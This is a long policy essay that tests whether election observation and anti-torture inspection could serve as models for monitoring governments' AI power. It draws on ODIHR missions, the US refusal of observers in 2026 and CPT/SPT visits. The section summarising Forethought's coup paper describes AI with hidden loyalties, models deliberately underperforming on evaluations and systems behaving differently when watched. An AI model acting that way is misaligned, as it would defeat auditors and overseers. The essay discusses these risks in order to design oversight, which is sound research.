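# Election Observation as a Model for Monitoring State AI Power: Where It Fits and Where It Breaks Down

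## How election observers work, and what monitoring state AI would have to see

In election observation, organised teams of outsiders, called missions, watch how a country runs an election, judge it against stated standards and publish their findings. The observers come from intergovernmental bodies, foreign parliaments and non-governmental organisations, usually at the invitation of the government whose election they assess. They cannot stop a vote, correct a count or annul a result, so their influence depends on whether other people believe their findings.

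Governments are acquiring AI systems for their armed forces, intelligence services, police and ministries, and outsiders can check very little of what these systems do. Election observation is an obvious model for checking them, since it is one of the few areas in which sovereign states routinely let foreigners examine how they handle power at home, but it is uncertain how well the model fits. Unlike an election, which has a date and happens mostly in public, government AI changes whenever someone updates the software, and its military uses often run on classified networks, the closed computer networks that governments keep for secret information.

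### A mission from first visit to final report

The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body with 57 participating states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. On 20 August 2026, ODIHR opened a mission in Sarajevo to observe Bosnia and Herzegovina's general elections on 4 October. It said then that it had deployed more than 470 missions in just over three decades (ODIHR, 2026).

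In ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* (2010), the process begins with a needs assessment mission, in which staff spend several days talking to election officials, parties, journalists and civic groups, and then recommend what to send. They can propose a full mission, a smaller one without election-day observers, a team of about a dozen analysts for particular issues, a handful of experts, or nothing. They may recommend nothing because voters and parties already trust the process, or because political competition is so limited, or the government has ignored so much earlier advice, that another report would only repeat the last one.

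ODIHR sent a full election observation mission to Bosnia and Herzegovina. It describes a typical full mission as having around 12 core experts, several dozen long-term observers and several hundred short-term observers, and this one was close to that size. According to ODIHR's *Bosnia and Herzegovina, General Elections, 4 October 2026*, the 13 core experts arrived on 19 August, and 26 long-term observers spread across the country on 28 August. They followed voter and candidate registration, campaign finance, the media, election disputes and the new voting technology, and published an interim report on 18 September. The short-term observers arrived on 30 September and worked in multinational pairs, watching polling stations open, people vote, officials count the ballots and higher offices add up the results.

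ODIHR had planned to ask OSCE states for 300 short-term observers. It fielded 272, according to Federalna's *Međunarodni posmatrači izbora pohvalili uvođenje novih tehnologija, zabilježeni određeni propusti* (2026), a report from a Bosnian public broadcaster. Delegations from four parliamentary bodies brought the total to 408 people from 41 countries.

ODIHR's *Genuine competition in Bosnia and Herzegovina’s elections in fragmented political environment* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings that observers presented the day after the vote. The authorities had introduced electronic devices countrywide for the first time to address old complaints about voter impersonation and fraudulent counting. The devices arrived late, which left little time to test them or train staff. In a fifth of the polling stations where observers watched the count, officials left out significant parts of the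 procedure. Observers found only minor discrepancies between the manual and electronic counts, and nobody obstructed their work.

Pairs of attentive observers with a questionnaire can establish most of this if they cover enough polling stations. The last comparison tests the machine's result by counting the paper ballots by hand, so nobody has to read the machine's code.

A mission that had watched only polling stations during Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 would have reported a good election. ODIHR observed the election from 26 February to 22 April and released its final report on 30 November (ODIHR, 2026). Its observers rated every stage of election day positively in the overwhelming majority of the polling stations they visited. But they also concluded that there had been no level playing field, because the ruling party had benefited from extensive misuse of public office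 and resources, biased media coverage and weak campaign finance rules.

That final report came more than seven months after the vote, rather than the about two months envisaged in ODIHR's handbook. The delay does limited harm in elections because the recommendations are meant for the next election. OSCE states have promised to follow up on them promptly, and a public ODIHR database tracks whether they do. In seven months, however, a government agency could already have replaced the AI system that a report describes.

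### The Declaration of Principles

The *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005) sets out the rules for international observers. More than 20 organisations helped draft it, and 55 now endorse it. It does not bind governments, as ODIHR acknowledges in its handbook, but observers have leverage because they can stay away. Under clause 12, an organisation should not mount a mission unless the host government accepts a list of conditions.

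The list starts with an invitation, or some other sign of willingness, early enough for observers to analyse the whole process. OSCE states gave a standing invitation to observe their national elections in the 1990 Copenhagen Document, so ODIHR regards a formal letter as unnecessary in principle. In practice governments send one anyway, so the absence of a letter can be ambiguous. For the United States in 2026, the news site IVN found no record of either a refusal or an invitation.

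Once inside the country, observers must have unimpeded access to every stage of the election and to all its technologies, including the procedures for certifying electronic voting. They must also be free to travel and to question election officials, security officials, journalists and every party, including disqualified ones. The government may not ask them to sign nondisclosure agreements about technologies or processes in return, because an observer who has promised silence is of little use to the public. This rule will be among the hardest to apply to AI, because monitors will probably never get near a military system without accepting some secrecy obligations, and if they accept all of them they may have nothing to publish.

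Clause 12 also bars observers from certifying a technology as acceptable. The *Declaration of Principles* gives no reason for this, but a plausible one is that a mission that had approved the machines would share responsibility for them and would find it hard to criticise them soon afterwards. The observers in Bosnia and Herzegovina reported on late deliveries, hurried training and matching counts without certifying the technology. People who worry about government AI may want to be told that a particular system is safe to rely on, which is the kind of verdict election observers decline to give.

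Several conditions protect the mission's independence. The government may not interfere in the choice of observers or cap their number, and it must accredit everyone the mission selects, as long as the mission meets reasonable and non-discriminatory requirements. Under clause 6, missions should not accept money or infrastructure from the government they observe, should be ready to disclose their funders, and may not include anyone with a conflict of interest.

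ODIHR itself depends partly on the governments whose elections it observes. In 2010, all its money for observation came from the OSCE budget, which the participating states approve by consensus, so any of them could in principle block it. States also lend ODIHR most of its long-term and short-term observers. To limit any one government's influence, ODIHR lets no state supply more than a tenth of the observers requested and does not let citizens observe elections in their own country.

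Under Clause 7, missions should announce their presence, mandate and size, issue a prompt statement after the vote, and publish a final report later. They may also hold private meetings with officials, but these do not replace the public findings. The host government must allow all of this without interference.

It must also guarantee that no authority will pressure, threaten or punish anyone, citizen or foreigner, who works for the mission or gives it information. In an election, this protects people such as a local official who describes an altered tally sheet. For state AI, the guarantee would have to protect engineers, soldiers and civil servants. They may be the only people who can explain what a system does, and secrecy laws may forbid them to speak.

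Under Clause 11, an organisation should not send a mission where people are likely to see its presence as legitimising a clearly undemocratic process. If it does go, it should say publicly that its presence implies no such legitimacy. The risk of giving false legitimacy seems greater with AI, because hardly anyone could tell a real inspection of a military AI system from a guided tour, whereas anyone can form some opinion of an election campaign.

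Two less prominent provisions would suit AI monitoring fairly well. Clause 5 lets a specialised mission examine a single issue, provided it states clearly that it draws no conclusion about the election as a whole. Clause 14 gives parties and candidates the right to monitor the process themselves, because they have a stake in it. Election observers therefore work among thousands of motivated amateurs who will complain if something goes wrong. Government AI has no comparable group watching it. Opposition legislators come closest, but they often lack both the security clearance and the technical staff.

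### State AI power, and the case for watching it

State AI power is what a government can do with the AI systems it owns, buys or commands, including military, intelligence, policing and surveillance uses. The term refers to capacity, so a government that can track every phone in a city, or send out armed drones without needing a soldier's cooperation, has gained a great deal of it even if it has not yet done either. A ministry gains very little by drafting its letters with a chatbot.

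*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to carry out orders and officials have to administer them, and their reluctance to break the law has been a check on rulers throughout history. AI systems that can replace those people remove the check. The paper describes three risk factors.

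**AI loyal to institutional leaders** follows one person or a small group, where a human workforce would have divided allegiances. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will carry out an illegal order. The arrangement could be public, and a head of state can make a respectable argument for it as commander-in-chief. But the details that determine whom the robots obey would be in design documents, training instructions and contracts, and there would be little time to read them in a war or other emergency. A monitor would need those texts, test results showing how the robots handle conflicting orders, and a count of how many systems answer to the same person.

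An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. Researchers at Forethought think AI company executives are the most likely culprits, though government officials or foreign adversaries could also be responsible. An executive could have the company's AI research systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation would pass it on until a compromised model reached the army. Ordinary acceptance tests might not catch it, because the model could be trying to pass them. Auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and its training code, and they might still miss the loyalty if the company's AI were much better than their own.

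This factor also complicates the idea of monitoring governments. The problem could start at the supplier, before any official had touched the system.

A few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's, which they could use for planning, hacking or weapons design. As of April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. A small group could conceal its lead, and a secretly loyal model could help by deliberately doing badly on evaluations. To detect this, a monitor would have to know which models exist, who uses them and how much computing power each user gets.

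Watching an election does not change what is marked on the ballots, and a party that doubts the result can ask for a recount. An AI system may behave differently when it is being watched, and monitors have no equivalent of a recount to check whom it is loyal to.

The paper argues from mechanisms and invented scenarios, since no such coup has taken place. It says that all three factors require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that the two kinds of loyalty also require wide deployment in governments or armies. It judges that planting a hidden loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed was very difficult at that time, and it accepts that detection will improve along with deception. A monitor would also be useful against abuses short of a coup. The paper warns that obedient AI in the civil administration could make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents easier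 without any military involvement. Records of who commands a system and what it will refuse to do would expose preparations for a coup, and they would help expose these abuses too.

In their 2026 essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. All of these conditions must hold. A police force that buys face recognition has gained power through AI, but the purchase by itself does not disempower a majority, let alone permanently.

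Entrenchment poses the most serious problem for the election model. Election observers can take time over their final report because it can be applied at the next election. Stead and Hobbs describe situations that offer no second chance, in which a leader no longer needs generals and officials who might turn on him, or citizens have lost the leverage that their work used to give them. A monitor of state AI would have to report before that point.

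Outsiders are still far from being able to see any of this. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector of AI-written text over about 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. The 2021 documents scored near zero, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The method is cheap and doesn't require anyone's permission. But it measures who drafts with a language model, not who can give orders to a drone, and Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using it mainly to decide where to look more closely.

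### Earlier proposals, and six questions

Searches of the web and preprint servers found no full comparison between election observation and the monitoring of state AI, though one may still exist. Most writers who look for a precedent turn to arms control, often using the slogan "IAEA for AI", which refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, includes a proposal for an inspection body modelled on the organisations that police the chemical weapons and nuclear test bans. It would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked unusual. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have historically been unwilling to demand one when the suspect has a powerful patron. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay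 on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the politics more directly. It draws on 128 historical arms-control agreements, in which monitoring powers and compliance burdens grew together while the power to contest lagged behind.

Election observers have begun to write about AI, but as a threat to elections. The National Democratic Institute's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* (2026) is a guide for citizen observers who want to track generative AI in campaigns, which is a different job from tracking the state's use of AI between elections. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* comes closest to proposing domestic observers for state AI. A short item in it recommends that civil society build the means to monitor government AI use and to request information about it.

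Six questions make it possible to compare monitors as different as an election mission, a prison inspectorate and a nuclear safeguards agency.

1. Who consents? A government can agree afresh each time, or it can give standing consent: agreement given once, by treaty or statute, to inspections that need no fresh invitation. With AI, the company that supplies the system may have to agree as well.
2. When does the monitor look? The 2026 missions in Hungary and in Bosnia and Herzegovina each lasted about eight weeks, around a date that everyone knew in advance. A government that knows the dates of an AI inspection can tidy up beforehand and change the system afterwards.
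3. What can it see? The answer depends on the access norm, the rule or settled expectation about what a monitor may see, whom it may question and when. A right to enter a building is worth little if the evidence is in a training file that nobody has to hand over.
4. What does it judge against? ODIHR applies the Copenhagen commitments, human rights treaties and national law. Without an agreed standard, a monitor of AI can describe what it finds but has no basis for calling it a violation.
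5. Who reads the report? Election findings go to everyone at once. Where secrets are involved, the alternative is two-tier reporting, with a full classified report for authorised readers and a shorter public one, and then the public has to trust whoever did the shortening.
6. Who could capture it? Capture is the loss of a monitor's independence to those it monitors or to others with a stake in its findings. Money and gifts are the familiar routes. A monitor of AI might also come to depend on the government for security clearances, and on the supplier for the tools and expertise without which it could not read the system at all.

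## The United States in 2026: what happens when no invitation comes

The United States let the OSCE observe 12 federal elections in a row from 2002 to 2024, including six midterms. It sent no invitation for the midterms of 3 November 2026. In mid-September, an ODIHR spokesperson said the office was still waiting for one (Cohen, 2026, *These international observers have monitored US elections for decades*). ODIHR sends its needs assessment team only after an invitation arrives, and in earlier election years it had already published the assessment by mid-September.

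On 23 September, ODIHR (2026) and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, whose members observe elections alongside it, announced that they had not been invited. They called the decision regrettable and "not in line with" the 1990 Copenhagen Document. In that document, the participating states agreed that foreign and domestic observers can improve an election, and committed to inviting observers from other participating states and from suitable private organisations, as far as national law permits. The commitment is political, so no court can enforce it. The limit set by national law also matters in the United States, where each state decides who may enter its polling stations.

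ODIHR did not send a mission, despite the standing invitation in the 1990 Copenhagen Document. A mission needs visas, accreditation and officials who will talk to it. The document gave ODIHR grounds to complain but no means of obtaining them.

Seven weeks earlier, ODIHR (2026) had used the same wording about Russia, which did not invite observers to its parliamentary elections either. But it criticized Russia more harshly, calling the decision "of serious concern" and part of a pattern of disregard for OSCE commitments.

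### The administration's reasons

In October officials began to defend the decision. A State Department official said the OSCE should concentrate its limited resources on elections where it could have the greatest impact (Hindustan Times, *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms*, 2026). A White House spokesperson defended the decision on principle, telling The Hill that American elections would be "administered, participated in, and observed by American citizens" (quoted in Heilprin, *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*, 2026).

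The first reason has some merit, since ODIHR itself sometimes recommends sending no observers. But ODIHR makes that recommendation after a needs assessment, and without an invitation it did not conduct one. The second reason would rule out foreign observers at every American election, however much money the OSCE had, and it is hard to reconcile with a commitment that explicitly covers foreign observers. Neither reason explains why Donald Trump's first administration invited the OSCE to observe the 2018 midterms.

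Relations with the OSCE had also soured. Cohen notes that in December 2025 a senior State Department official threatened that the United States would leave unless the organisation made serious reforms, including a much smaller budget and more engagement with Russia.

### Who watched instead

The Justice Department planned to send about 1,000 monitors, its largest monitoring effort ever. *Here's what you need to know about Department of Justice election monitors* (Walker, 2026) explains that these monitors are a normal feature of American elections. They visit polling places to check that everyone follows federal laws such as the Voting Rights Act.

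In the past, the department's monitors mostly went to areas with a history of discrimination. According to CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), an analysis by a global alliance of civil society groups, most would this time go to Democratic strongholds, on grounds of election security. After civil rights groups went to court, the department declared that it would not use law enforcement or immigration agents as monitors. Some states still planned to keep the monitors at a distance from polling stations.

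These monitors may have been conscientious, but they worked for an administration whose party was on the ballot. That conflict of interest would bar them from any mission that followed the Declaration of Principles.

Michigan had independent observers. The Carter Center, which has observed more than 100 elections worldwide, joined the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Foundation to train local volunteers. The volunteers were to assess whether officials followed election laws and procedures consistently and accurately, according to the Carter Center's *Ford and Carter Presidential Centers Announce Partnership to Monitor Michigan Midterm Elections* (2026). CIVICUS describes international observers as shut out. Press coverage mentions no mission from the Organization of American States, which had observed earlier US elections, though a small delegation could have gone unreported.

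Voting itself went fairly well. In *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*, Huseman (2026) reported that problems were sporadic and manageable. Floods closed a few polling places, and a programming error disrupted vote tabulation across Westchester County, New York.

An OSCE mission would probably have had more to say about the months before the vote, as the mission to Hungary did. CIVICUS lists aggressive redrawing of district boundaries, error-prone federal citizenship checks and attempts to restrict postal voting. ODIHR had wanted to analyse how the legal framework had changed since 2024. In 2018, OSCE observers found the midterms highly competitive but concluded that voting rights were not guaranteed for all groups (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *US elections highly competitive, but voting rights not guaranteed for all groups*, 2018). In 2026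 the OSCE produced no comparable national assessment, and the Ford-Carter volunteers covered one state.

### Why governments invite observers at all

Governments that invite foreigners to judge their elections risk being accused of cheating, which makes the practice odd. In *Catch Us If You Can*, the political scientist Susan Hyde (2011) asks how it became an international norm when it solved no problem that governments shared and no activists had campaigned for it, and she answers that it began as a signal.

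The argument starts from the premise that being seen as a democracy brings rewards such as aid, trade, investment and membership of international organizations. A government that plans to hold an honest election but isn't trusted can make a more convincing claim to those rewards if it lets outsiders watch. Observers are a much greater risk to a government that cheats than to an honest one, so an invitation is evidence of honesty. Costa Rica was an early example, inviting a delegation from the Organization of American States in 1962.

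As inviting observers becomes more common among honest governments, people begin to suspect those that don't invite them, because they assume a government with nothing to hide would do so. Dishonest governments then have a reason to invite observers too, and to try to cheat without being noticed.

By 2017, observers were watching around 80% of all elections, up from less than 30% in 1989, according to The Economist's *What do Election Observers Do?* (2017). The article described refusing to invite observers as almost an outright admission of fraud. Even Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe and Alexander Lukashenko were inviting foreign monitors. The article also cites an estimate by Judith Kelley of Duke University that politicians cheat blatantly about 17% of the time even with observers present.

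As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that a government gains 10 from a democratic reputation, loses 1 by hosting observers, and loses 20 if it is exposed as a cheat. An honest government that invites observers ends up with 9. A cheat with a 40% risk of exposure can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 − 1 = −3, so it does better to invite nobody and stay at 0. At this stage, only honest governments invite observers.

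Now suppose the payoff for refusing is −5, because people have begun to read refusal as guilt. The cheat prefers −3 to −5 and invites the observers. If the observers improve and expose 60% of cheats, the cheat can expect −9 from inviting them and goes back to refusing, unless the payoff for refusing also falls below −9. So as observers get better at exposing cheats, people must punish refusal more heavily for cheats to keep inviting them.

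The risk of exposure was often lower than governments feared. In *The Observers Observed*, Carothers (1997) judged that many missions could detect little beyond blatant ballot-stuffing. But officials new to observers tended to overestimate them, he argued, and this deterred some fraud. Observers helped expose fraud by Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 and Manuel Noriega in Panama in 1989. In 1996, more than a thousand foreign observers watched Boris Yeltsin win re-election in Russia. Most endorsed the process and paid relatively little attention to the biased state television and his campaign's almost certain use of state resources.

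Some governments keep observers out without openly refusing them. Georgia invited ODIHR to its 2025 local elections too late for the office to observe them properly, so it did not come, JAMnews reported. Tajikistan's delays over accreditation led to the cancellation of another mission that year, according to The Fulcrum's *The new fight over election observation*. A government can also invite friendlier observers. The Economist describes Russian- and Chinese-backed missions that readily endorse fraudulent elections.

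### What the refusal cost Washington

If Hyde is right, people will read a refusal as a sign of guilt, and many did. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) said the decision added to fears of serious human rights problems around the elections. Senator Jeanne Shaheen called it deeply antithetical to the spirit of American democracy, and several news outlets grouped the United States with Russia and Belarus.

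But Kelley told Cohen that the refusal "doesn't send any new signals". She thought it only confirmed that American democracy was under threat and that the administration disdained international organisations. If she is right, most of the people who disapproved had already made up their minds.

The administration seems to have faced nothing worse than criticism for not inviting observers. Klasfeld (2026), in *‘Unprecedented’: US snubs international election monitors*, wrote in October that the decision had received little attention at home, and there are no reports of any government responding with sanctions or reduced trade. In terms of the toy example, the administration had little to gain from a good OSCE report and almost nothing to lose by refusing. Even an honest government in that position might refuse simply because it disliked the organisation, so the refusal is weak evidence that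 the administration meant to cheat. The quiet election day doesn't settle the question either, because courts had already blocked several of the administration's measures.

The American case shows the limits of Hyde's argument without refuting it. Governments have reason to signal by inviting observers when they are under suspicion and want something from those who suspect them. For decades the United States was mostly on the other side, supplying many of the observers and many of the rewards for being democratic. It had its own reasons to accept observers at home, and Shaheen gave one when she said the country should meet the standards it expects of other democracies.

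The greater harm may be to election observation itself. If governments refuse observers for many different reasons, refusal stops looking like a sign of guilt, and dishonest governments have less reason to risk inviting them. That has not happened yet on any scale. Hungary and Bosnia and Herzegovina both hosted ODIHR missions in 2026.

### Could the same pressure work for AI?

ODIHR could complain on 23 September because the vote had a known date, six weeks away. A defence ministry that never asks outsiders to examine its targeting software misses no deadline, so there is no particular day when anyone would notice. The lack of an invitation would not look unusual either, because no government is known to invite foreign observers regularly to examine its military or intelligence AI.

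It is also unclear who would punish a refusal. Aid donors and opposition parties can put pressure on some governments that keep election observers away. But many voters would probably be glad that foreigners were not inspecting their army's software, and allied governments have secrets of their own to protect.

Secrecy would remain a problem even if the other three were solved. Hyde's signal works because a cheating government has much more to lose from observers than an honest one. With military AI, an honest government also has a lot to lose, since an inspection could reveal a system's weaknesses to an enemy. If lost secrets raise its loss from hosting observers to 30, from 1 in the toy example, it will refuse unless it would lose more than 20 by refusing. Outsiders could then learn almost nothing from a refusal, because honest and dishonest governments would both refuse.

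The best reply is that election observation also started without a common practice or an audience that punished refusal. When Costa Rica invited observers in 1962, governments were not generally expected to do so. That expectation grew because some governments wanted to be believed and used invitations to show that they deserved it.

Outside review of state AI could begin with civilian systems, such as software that flags welfare claims for fraud or matches faces for the police, where an honest government has fewer secrets to protect. These systems have no equivalent of an election date, but a law could require a review before a system goes into use and every year afterwards. Other countries could reward governments that accept reviews, for instance by giving them easier access to advanced chips. The first reviewers might not need to be very good if officials overestimated them, as they once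 overestimated election observers. That advantage would probably be brief, because the company that built the system could tell the government what reviewers were likely to find.

This seems plausible for welfare offices and police forces, but much less so for armies and intelligence services. It would also be slow. Twenty-seven years after Costa Rica's invitation, most elections still had no international observers, and the practice spread quickly only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

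### An inquiry without an invitation

The OSCE has one procedure that can go ahead without an invitation. Under the Moscow Mechanism, which the participating states agreed in 1991, a state can start an expert inquiry into another if it believes that a particularly serious threat to the OSCE's commitments on human rights and democracy has arisen there, and if at least nine other states support the request. The states making the request choose an expert, known as a rapporteur, from a standing list. The state under inquiry may choose a second, and those two then pick a third.

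The state being investigated cannot veto the inquiry, which is unusual in an organisation that takes most of its decisions by consensus. In a sense it consented in 1991, much as governments consent once, by treaty, to visits from anti-torture inspectors. But it can still keep the rapporteurs out of the country.

ODIHR did not observe Belarus's presidential election in August 2020 because no timely invitation came. Lukashenko claimed a landslide, and police detained thousands of people in the protests that followed. In September, 17 states, including the United States, invoked the Moscow Mechanism and appointed Wolfgang Benedek, an Austrian professor of international law, to investigate. Belarus did not cooperate, so Benedek worked from abroad, interviewing witnesses remotely and examining hundreds of written submissions along with medical records, photographs and video.

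About six weeks after the request, Benedek concluded that the election had been neither free nor fair and that the security forces had committed torture and ill-treatment on a massive scale. He recommended a new election, but Lukashenko stayed in power. Benedek could not enter the detention centres or question the officers who had given the orders. He also could not recount the ballots, so he could show that the official result was not credible without being able to establish the true one.

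A rapporteur investigating state AI from abroad would have less evidence. People beaten by the police can describe what happened to them, but someone stopped because software flagged them may never learn that software was involved. Procurement records, leaked manuals and engineers who have left the country could reveal that a system exists and roughly what it is for, but they would be much less likely to reveal which version is running today, who can change its instructions or whether it would refuse an illegal order.

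The mechanism also takes effect late. Ten states must agree that a serious threat has already arisen, which is feasible once a government has started using AI to round up its opponents. But the states may have no evidence to cite while the government is still quietly putting its armed drones under one person's command.

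## European and UN torture inspectors: consent given once, visits without notice

Wolfgang Benedek had to study Belarus's detention centres from abroad. In most of Europe, inspectors from the Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) can enter such places because the government agreed to it by treaty years earlier. The CPT is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The United Nations has a similar body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT), for countries that have joined the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture.

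Both bodies work on standing consent, so a government that has joined one of these treaties has already agreed to every later visit.

### What a government signs

Under the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987), each state must permit visits to any place in its jurisdiction where a public authority deprives people of their liberty, whatever the place is officially called. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (1987) issued with the treaty, this includes police cells, psychiatric hospitals, military detention, private institutions that hold people for the state, and places that hold people without a formal decision to detain them. The duty continues in wartime, although the Convention's committee (CPT) does not visit places that the Red Cross regularly visits under the Geneva Conventions.

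States cannot attach reservations to the treaty, and security services are not exempt. In autumn 2025, the CPT inspected the detention centre of Azerbaijan's State Security Service in Baku, according to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026).

The CPT must tell the government that it intends to visit, but after that it may enter any place of detention at any time. The treaty sets no minimum interval between the notification and the visit. The drafters expected the committee to normally give reasonable warning and list the places it planned to visit. But they accepted that a visit might sometimes follow the notification immediately, and that inspectors could add places once they were in the country. So a ministry usually knows that inspectors are coming, but the staff at a particular police station may not.

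Once inside, inspectors may go wherever they like. They can interview detainees in private, with their own interpreters and no time limit. The government must give them a list of its places of detention and any other information they need for their work, though inspectors must follow national rules on matters such as medical secrecy. In places that are secret for defence reasons, the government can require a senior officer to accompany them, but that officer may not sit in on the private interviews.

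A government can object to a visit only in exceptional circumstances, and only on grounds of national defence, public safety, serious disorder in the place of detention, a detainee's medical condition, or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. Murdoch, in *The Work of the Council of Europe's Torture Committee*, notes that an objection is not a veto. The two sides must immediately discuss how the committee can do its job quickly, and in the meantime the government must keep the committee informed about the people the committee wanted to see.

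If the building itself is secret, the government can bring the detainee to another building to meet the inspectors. This is a simple form of managed access, in which inspectors can answer a stated question while unrelated secrets stay hidden. They don't need to see the radar equipment next door to find out how a prisoner is being treated.

Governments have limited influence over who inspects them. The European committee has one seat for each state in the treaty, and members serve as individuals. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers elects them from lists of candidates that national parliamentary delegations put forward. In exceptional cases, a government may turn away an outside expert, for instance someone who has shown bias or broken confidentiality, but it cannot turn away committee members.

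The CPT's funding is less well protected. In 2025 it made a record 22 visits, helped by special funds from member states and a voluntary contribution from Germany. That November it inspected police stations and prisons in Germany. There is no sign that it treated Germany leniently, but under the Declaration of Principles, election missions should not take money from a government they are observing.

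### Secrecy in exchange for access

In return for this access, the inspectors must keep what they learn confidential, even after they leave office. They send the government a report with recommendations, and the CPT publishes it only if that government asks.

Election observers would have to refuse these terms, since the Declaration of Principles rules out nondisclosure agreements. The CPT can accept them because its purpose is to improve the treatment of detainees by working with the government, not to rule on whether a state has broken the law. A minister may be more willing to let inspectors into the country's worst cells if their criticism comes first in a private letter.

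Most of the committee's reports are eventually published. By 4 November 2026, it had made 569 visits and published 518 reports, according to the CPT's *Preventing torture in Europe* (2026). By February 2026, 20 states had agreed in advance to the publication of every future report on them. The CPT lists 46 reports that were still unpublished at the end of 2025, 23 of them about Russia. Perhaps refusing to publish began to look suspicious once most governments published, as Hyde argues happened with refusing to invite election observers.

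If a government won't cooperate or refuses to improve matters, the CPT can make a public statement without the government's consent. The committee must first hear the government's views, and two-thirds of its members must agree. The treaty gives the committee no stronger sanction.

It is hard to tell how much difference the inspections have made. The CPT reports that ill-treatment to extract confessions is no longer a problem in most of the countries it covers, but in 2025 it saw abuse returning in places that had made progress. Cameras in police stations and access to lawyers have probably helped as well.

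### Ukraine turns the UN inspectors away

The SPT also has a mandate to make unannounced visits, as Ukrainska Pravda's *UN Delegation Denied Access to Alleged SBU Illegal Detention Sites* (2016) notes. On 19 May 2016, four of its inspectors began an eight-day visit to Ukraine. They had heard many serious allegations that the Ukrainian security service, the SBU, was detaining people in several parts of the country and might be torturing them. The SBU would not let them into some of the places they wanted to check.

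On 25 May, a day before the visit was due to end, the delegation suspended it. Its head, Malcolm Evans, said publicly that the refusal breached Ukraine's obligations under the Optional Protocol, according to ZMINA's *UN torture prevention body suspends Ukraine visit citing obstruction* (2016). The delegation added that the refusal had compromised the integrity of the visit so badly that it could not fully carry out its mandate, according to RFE/RL's *UN Torture Group Suspends Ukraine Visit Over Obstructions*. The SPT had by then carried out more than 40 missions and had suspended only one other partway through, Fox News reported.

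The next day, the head of the SBU, Vasyl Hrytsak, defended keeping the inspectors out of its premises in Mariupol and Kramatorsk, saying that the service held no detainees there. According to Human Rights House Foundation, another official said that the SBU had refused because the delegation included a Russian citizen.

The second explanation is partly persuasive, since Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces near both cities. But no inspectorate could accept the first, because inspectors would never find a secret prison if they had to take a security service's word for which of its buildings held prisoners.

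By 27 May the two sides had held talks in Kyiv and agreed to work on access, according to the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *UN torture prevention experts welcome positive talks on resuming Ukraine visit* (2016). The inspectors returned from 5 to 9 September and got into the SBU's facilities. Evans said this had greatly helped them produce a comprehensive report, which they would send to the authorities (UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, 2016).

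The public suspension seems to have worked, but it took more than three months. If the SBU was holding anyone in those buildings in May, it had plenty of time to move them.

It probably helped that Ukraine depended heavily on Western support at the time and did not want a reputation for hiding prisoners from the UN. The inspectors also had a much simpler complaint than ODIHR had about the United States in 2026. The SPT could name the agency that had refused, the date and the treaty it had broken, while ODIHR could only point to a political commitment that Washington had not honoured.

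Under standing consent, inspectors can choose when to visit, and turning them away becomes news. That matters for AI, where a refusal might otherwise go unnoticed.

### Russia leaves the European convention

Russia joined the convention in 1998. Over the next 23 years the CPT visited it 30 times and inspected more than 450 places of detention. The CPT sent Moscow 27 reports, and Moscow allowed four to be published. The CPT also made five public statements about Russia's failure to cooperate in improving matters, according to the Council of Europe (2025). The findings still secret include those from ten visits to Chechnya and the rest of the North Caucasus between 2000 and 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Officially Withdraws From Europe’s Anti-Torture Convention* (2026).

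The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was still bound by the convention but practically stopped cooperating. It ignored the CPT's requests for visits and its questions about the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in a prison colony in 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Россия вышла из европейской конвенции против пыток* (2026).

Vladimir Putin signed a law on withdrawing from the convention on 29 September 2025, and Russia notified the Council of Europe on 30 October. A withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a twelve-month wait, which set Russia's for 1 November 2026. A CPT notice confirmed the date. Russian officials justified the withdrawal by saying that the Council had blocked the election of Russian members to the committee (Meduza (2025)). The Russian seat was vacant at the end of 2025, but so were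 those of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Georgia and Hungary.

Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with a Russian human rights group, expected the withdrawal to have no practical consequences because Russia had already stopped implementing the convention (RFE/RL, *Putin Marks Another Break From International Norms As Russia Exits Anti-Torture Pact*). Another Russian group, Crew Against Torture, thought the loss was real. It credited the convention with easing overcrowding, improving conditions in penal colonies and better protecting some inmates (The Moscow Times, 2025).

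Both may be right, since Smirnov was describing the years after 2022 and Crew Against Torture the whole period. If so, confidential inspections helped some Russian prisoners even though the Russian public saw almost none of the reports. But the treaty could not guarantee inspectors access once the government had stopped caring what the Council of Europe thought. Ukraine, though under invasion, still lets the CPT visit any place of detention whenever the committee chooses.

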